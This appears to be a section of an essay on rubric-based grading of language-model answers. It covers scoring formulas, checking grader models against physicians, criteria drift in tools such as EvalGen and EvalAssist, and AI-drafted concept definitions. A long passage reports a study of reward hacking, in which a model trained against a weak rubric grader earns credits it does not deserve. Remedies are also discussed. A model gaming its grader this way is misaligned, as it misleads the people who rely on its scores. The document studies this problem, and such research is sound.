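To rank whole answers, somebody also has to give the items points. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula for items that an answer either meets or does not:

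score = (points for desired things it contains + points for undesired things it leaves out) / all points

Suppose the item on crime is a must-have worth 5 points, an item on water use is a should-have worth 2, and recipes are something to avoid, worth 3. These points and the last two items are invented.

| Answer | Covers crime (5) | Covers water use (2) | Contains recipes (3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
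| A | Yes | No | Yes | (5 + 0 + 0) / 10 = 0.5 |
| B | No | Yes | No | (0 + 2 + 3) / 10 = 0.5 |
| Blank page | No | No | No | (0 + 0 + 3) / 10 = 0.3 |

By Dietz's definition, an answer that lacks a must-have is unacceptable. Yet points on other criteria can make up for a missing must-have, so answer B ties with answer A, and a blank page gets nearly a third of the marks. A true must-have needs a separate rule, as evening access does in the library example.

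### Checking a grader against physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses rubrics to grade answers in medical conversations. To check the grading model, researchers ask physicians whether an answer meets each rubric item and compare their verdicts with the model's. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) describes such a check for a Japanese version. Its reference set covers 997 items from 77 cases, and each item has a final verdict that settles any difference between two physicians.

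Balanced F1 measures agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, giving "met" and "not met" equal weight however common each is. The two physicians' agreement with each other was only 0.756. For English, the comparison used 52 cases that overlap with HealthBench's public data. On those cases, graders agreed with physicians at about 0.67, while physicians agreed with one another at 0.728, so the graders did slightly worse than a second physician would have.

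All the candidate graders for the Japanese version were stricter than the physicians. The team also set rules for rejecting a grader, for instance if its verdicts on the same items matched less than 90 per cent of the time over three rounds. A grader may favour models from its own developer, so the team also reports those models' ranks under a second grader.

Such checks show whether a grader applies the items roughly as a physician would, but not whether the items are the right ones. If a rubric has no item on telling a frightened patient when to call an ambulance, perfect agreement between physicians and the grader on the existing items won't correct the omission.

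### Criteria that appear only during grading

People often find out what they want from an answer only after seeing some. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, gave this the name criteria drift. They had built a tool called EvalGen for developers who have written a prompt and need to check what a model does with it. A developer uses it like this:

1. GPT-4, a language model, reads the prompt and suggests criteria, such as a word limit.
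2. The developer edits or deletes the suggestions and adds others.
3. GPT-4 writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as computer code or as instructions for a grader.
4. While waiting, the developer marks some outputs as good or bad.
5. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the version that best matches those marks and reports how closely it matches them.

The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, a tool that chooses criteria without human input. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73 per cent of the bad ones and SPADE's nine caught 49 per cent. Each tool wrongly rejected 39 per cent of the good ones. On 84 records drawn from calls between doctors and patients, each caught only a third of the bad outputs, though EvalGen needed fewer checks.

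This comparison somewhat favours EvalGen. Two of the researchers had graded all the outputs, and their team chose EvalGen's criteria, so those criteria probably matched the grades better than criteria chosen by an outsider would have.

Criteria drift was discovered in the second part of the work, a study of nine people who build products with language models and had answered a post on Twitter. Each spent up to 40 minutes using EvalGen and thinking aloud while a researcher watched over a video call. They checked a model that picked out and described up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. The model was instructed not to extract hashtags.

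Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them had required everything the model extracted to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the extracted items be proper nouns.

Participants interpreted the rule about hashtags in two ways. One thought that the model should not extract Nike at all from a tweet containing "#Nike", but worked out this reading only after grading several outputs. Another wanted Nike in the list as long as the # sign was removed. A third, puzzled by the same problem, said "it's hard to know until you see it". EvalGen gave the first two participants the same check, which tested for the # sign and so suited only the second.

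Participants' grades were unreliable too. One participant twice graded an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades. When asked whether the finished checks agreed with their grades, the nine participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues think the ratings were low mainly because participants were still unsure of their own criteria.

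The study had nine volunteers and one task, which is enough to show that criteria drift happens but not how common it is. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier research on the same behaviour in teachers, who often revise a marking scheme when they see which mistakes students make. The models in the study are now old, and newer graders probably make fewer mistakes, but even with a better grader the participants would still have had to work out what they meant by "no hashtags".

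### What a later study adds

In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) watched 15 engineers and data scientists at their own company, IBM, write criteria for three kinds of text: summaries of news articles, answers from a human-resources chatbot, and an invitation to an office Christmas party. Participants did each task twice, once with a grader that judged each text separately against a scale and once with a grader that compared texts in pairs. They could revise the criterion and rerun the grader until they were satisfied.

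Participants had to define "inclusive" for the invitation. Some required the email to mention many holidays, such as Hanukkah, Kwanzaa and Diwali, so that nobody felt left out. Others wanted it to mention no particular culture at all. An email that met one criterion would fail the other. One participant took the word to be about money and wrote a criterion that kept presents under $40.

When participants used a scale, 37 per cent of their changes made a definition more specific. One participant added that the email should use words such as "holiday" and "festive". That is a poor definition of inclusive writing in general, though it may be good advice for this invitation. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people more varied examples to prevent such narrow criteria. Another 18 per cent of changes replaced the grader model. This can fix a real fault, but it lets people keep trying graders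 until one's grades match their own.

The study confirms that people revise their criteria but gives less evidence about why. The 15 participants ran 131 evaluations over 90 tasks, about one and a half per task, so on many tasks they must have stopped after the first. Those who continued could see the grader's verdicts and explanations. Some may have changed their minds about what they wanted, which is criteria drift, while others may only have looked for wording that the grader would apply correctly.

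### Why the list cannot be finished in advance

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before looking at outputs. Their evidence supports this for tasks like theirs, where instructions that seemed clear had two meanings. They also suspect that criteria may never settle, and compare graders to courts, which keep meeting cases that earlier rulings don't cover, but their 40-minute sessions were too short to test this.

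Changing criteria can improve them or just lower the standard. The participant who worked out what to do about Nike learned something about the aim. The two who went from "all" to "most" may have realised that the strict rule was unreasonable, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. The Welfare Quality scientists similarly scored lameness more leniently after learning how common it was. Developers can more easily tell an improvement from a lowered standard if they write down the reason for each change when they make it.

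Drift also makes scores depend partly on the order of grading. If a grader relaxes her criterion at the fortieth output, she has judged the first 39 more strictly than the rest and has to grade them again. Since the criteria depend on what one model tends to produce, they may also need review whenever the developer changes the prompt or the model.

### Asking a model to define the concept

Some of this confusion comes from starting with an undefined word such as "inclusive". Defining a concept properly takes a lot of work, so developers often skip it. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could help define two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, which concerns how empathetic people find a chatbot.

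Each definition consists of patterns with gaps. One pattern for hate-based rhetoric is a text that refers to a [target group] and conveys an [expression of hate] towards it. Each gap has a list of possible values, each with its own definition. An expression of hate, for instance, can be a slur, a negative stereotype or a comparison with animals or disease.

The researchers used OpenAI's o3 model to define concepts in two ways. In the simpler one, they gave it a single prompt explaining the task and the standards for a good definition. In the other, several copies of the model shared the work. One wrote a report on the literature, others played a panel of experts who proposed examples from different points of view, and two more took turns drafting and criticising the definition. For comparison, the researchers rewrote a published definition of each concept in the same format.

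Two experts, one for each concept, spent about 15 hours each scoring the three definitions from 1 to 5.

| | Hate: one prompt | Hate: several agents | Hate: published | Empathy: one prompt | Empathy: several agents | Empathy: published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Link to things one can observe | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Fineness of distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

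The model helped most with fine distinctions. It was much less reliable on clarity, where three of its four definitions got the lowest possible score. The published definitions scored badly partly because they weren't written for this format, so the table doesn't show that the model defines concepts better than scholars do.

Most of the model's mistakes were inconsistencies. In one definition of hate-based rhetoric, the description of target groups named several protected characteristics, but the list of values left some out and added migration status. Another entry defined "groups by race and ethnicity" as "references to groups by race and ethnicity". For emotional support, one definition of empathy gave a search pattern for phrases such as "here for you". A computer can apply that pattern easily, but a chatbot could use the phrase without comforting anyone.

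Using several agents did not reliably produce a better definition. Its main advantage was a written record of how the definition came about, but the results were mixed there too. For empathy, the expert gave the record 2 out of 5 for how easily its decisions and sources could be traced, and gave the published work 5.

Agarwal and colleagues also measured how much the definitions had in common. They labelled the same texts under two definitions and scored how well one set of labels predicted the other. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing from how common each label is. The scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 for hate-based rhetoric and from 0.12 to 0.32 for empathy. A team that accepts the first draft of a definition is therefore choosing between quite different ideas of empathy, possibly without knowing it.

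The evidence is thin, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. Both experts are co-authors, and they could often recognise which method had produced a definition. Nobody has yet tested whether these definitions lead to better grading.

A model can still collect rival meanings, draft the patterns and find where a list doesn't match its own description. It can detect that "migration status" appears in only one of the two, but somebody responsible for the test has to decide whether it belongs, and so whether insults aimed at migrants should count as hate-based rhetoric. The simulated experts cannot decide this either, and Agarwal and colleagues say that they are no substitute for real experts or for the communities affected.

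### When the rubric becomes a training reward

Developers also use rubrics to train models. The model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, any difference between meeting the rubric's items and giving a good answer shows up in the model's answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured this difference. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions. Some runs used a cheap and fairly inaccurate grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models from different companies rechecked the answers at regular intervals but did not influence the training.

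At each check, the researchers took the items that the grader had newly credited since the previous check. They counted how many of these credits all three stronger models rejected, giving more weight to items worth more points.

| Grader used in training | Medical: wrong credits | Science: wrong credits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

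By the end of training with the weaker grader, most of the model's apparent progress at each step was false. On HealthBench, an outside test, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its grader reached its best score, 0.293, after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316. Wrong credits from the weaker grader rose in the same way during training of larger versions of the model.

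The researchers classified, by cause, more than 53,000 cases in which the grader wrongly gave credit. In 36 per cent, the item asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In 35 per cent, the grader credited something the answer didn't say. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. Dietz's avocado item could lead to the first mistake, because it asks about both crime and law enforcement. Dietz wants each item to cover a single point, and splitting this one into two questions would be safer.

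A better grader reduces this kind of substitution, but it cannot make up for what the rubric leaves out. Even when a model was trained with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred it to the original model, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

The formula allows items that penalise bad content, but every item in these rubrics carried positive points. An answer could therefore gain points by mentioning more things and usually lost none by adding a false or irrelevant claim. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this explains the result, which resembles empty compliance, though their evidence is only a correlation.

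Language models were the judges on both sides of this comparison, which limits how much it proves. Models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading models, used as judges, together gave only about as much information as two independent votes. That study used a different task, but agreement among three models is still weaker evidence than agreement among three physicians.

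### Attempts at a remedy

One remedy is to stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and compare how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The difference should shrink as training succeeds, because the model learns to give such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, this measure closely followed the scores from the three stronger models (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of their peak. The training grader's own scores kept rising almost to the end, so they did not show when to stop. But the measure uses answers written with the rubric in view as its target, so it cannot detect what the rubric itself leaves out.

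Other researchers change the rubric or how training uses it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method in which developers remove a random selection of items at every training step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. Every 20 steps, they also have a stronger judge regrade answers to unfamiliar questions, and they count the items that only the training grader credits. Removing items at random makes it harder for the model to exploit any one of them, but it cannot supply a missing item, because a rubric with no item on false claims still has none after others are removed.

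*RubricArmor* (2026) makes a similar objection and proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes revising the items during training, in response to the model's errors, while keeping the original requirements. This is a kind of deliberate criteria drift, carried out by a computer instead of a person. If the original requirements left out something that patients care about, the revisions may leave it out too. The best test of these methods would be to show the resulting answers to people who have never seen the rubric.

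For some qualities, it may be impossible to write a rubric item in advance. In their essay on machine-generated language, *Optimization Is Not All You Need*, Hua and Raley (2026) argue that a procedure can measure how improbable a phrase is but cannot determine whether it is an error or an invention. This matters more for fiction than for medical advice, but every item in a rubric for "creative" writing would have this problem.

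### Who should propose the criteria

Dietz wants people to decide what matters and models only to check whether answers contain it. Under this rule, a model may tidy the wording of a criterion but may not suggest one. If a model suggests criteria, it helps set the standard for judging other models, and answers may score well merely because they sound like something a model would write. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion when they see it first, which is a form of over-reliance.

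EvalGen begins by having a model suggest criteria, which Dietz forbids. Eight of its nine users were pleasantly surprised that the suggestions matched what they wanted, and one said that they helped with writer's block. Dietz's argument gives a reason for caution, because someone who receives seven sensible criteria may recognise them all as her own and never think of an eighth. Neither project compared lists that people wrote with and without suggestions, so the disagreement remains open. A team could write its own list first and then ask a model for additions, which takes little extra effort and addresses most of Dietz's concern.

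Dietz also tries to make criteria drift happen earlier. Before the user commits to an item, the tool shows her which answers the item would match, so she can notice an unexpected reading of it. This should catch many problems, but only those that appear in the answers she sees. Dietz presents the tool as a prototype and reports no trial with users. The scoring method is better established, since researchers have used such items to evaluate search systems for about two decades.

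### Grading before seeing the grade

A second practice is for people to grade a sample themselves before they see any verdict from the model. Two of EvalGen's nine users started by grading and found it very useful. Another, who had not, said, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first". This evidence is encouraging but weak. The experiment on over-reliance by Buçinca and colleagues offers somewhat better support, though its participants were judging meals rather than texts.

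The sample also lets a team measure how often the grader is wrong, as the physicians' verdicts do for HealthBench. This check is standard and well tested. It works best with at least two people, since using only one would have hidden the Japanese physicians' disagreements. Teams shouldn't limit the sample to answers that the model marks as uncertain, because, as Dietz points out, a model can be confident and wrong, and nobody would then see those mistakes.

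### Recording whose values set the standard

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes 45 questions for anyone who uses a language model as a judge. Many are technical, such as which version of the model the team used. Others are about how the team chose the criteria, what the criteria miss and whose values they embed. One is whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised that kind of objection to Smart Check.

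The questions draw on established research about measurement, but Chehbouni and colleagues report no test of whether answering them improves a rubric. A hurried team could answer "the values of our users" and move on. Even so, a false or empty written answer gives outsiders something to challenge, which they lack when a company publishes only a score. The cards would be more useful if someone outside the team had to read them before anyone used the results.

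Several of the questions concern revision. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend a small pilot with both random and difficult cases, after which the team may change its criteria or even its definition of the concept. They also ask what made the team stop revising and, for a system in daily use, how often the team will recheck the judge. Shankar and colleagues also want developers to keep grading new outputs after launch. These proposals are sensible given what is known about drift, but neither group has tested a timetable for the checks.

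Regularly revising a rubric makes it harder to compare scores over time. If a chatbot scores 0.6 in January and 0.7 in June under a new rubric, the increase may come from better answers or from the new criteria. A team can find out by keeping the January answers and grading them again under the June rubric. Paying people to regrade them would often cost too much, but a model may be able to do it in an afternoon.

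### What stays expensive when grading is cheap

Hill thinks that if grading costs almost nothing, organisations might grade far more than they do now. A firm that checks a tenth of its transactions against three criteria could check all of them against twenty. His example of low-cost grading is Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI sells for fast, structured decisions such as sorting or scoring documents. Hill treats the company's figures on speed and cost as unverified claims, and his argument is conceptual.

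Choosing the right criterion would still take effort even after applying it became easy. A model can establish that a proposal meets every item in a rubric, but the rubric may still omit something the organisation ought to care about. A consistent grader would also apply a bad criterion to every case.

More grading could create more work for people. If a firm checks 1,000 of its 10,000 documents and sends 5 per cent of the checked ones to a person, she has 50 to read. If it checks all 10,000 and sends the same share, she has 500. Hill presents this only as a possibility, because better graders may send fewer cases to people and he has no data on which effect is larger.

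Models can also save time on writing criteria, but each extra draft gives experts more to read and compare. Agarwal and colleagues used o3 to draft whole definitions from a single prompt, and some parts were good. But the experts needed about 15 hours each to judge three definitions of one concept, and they found contradictions that the model had missed.
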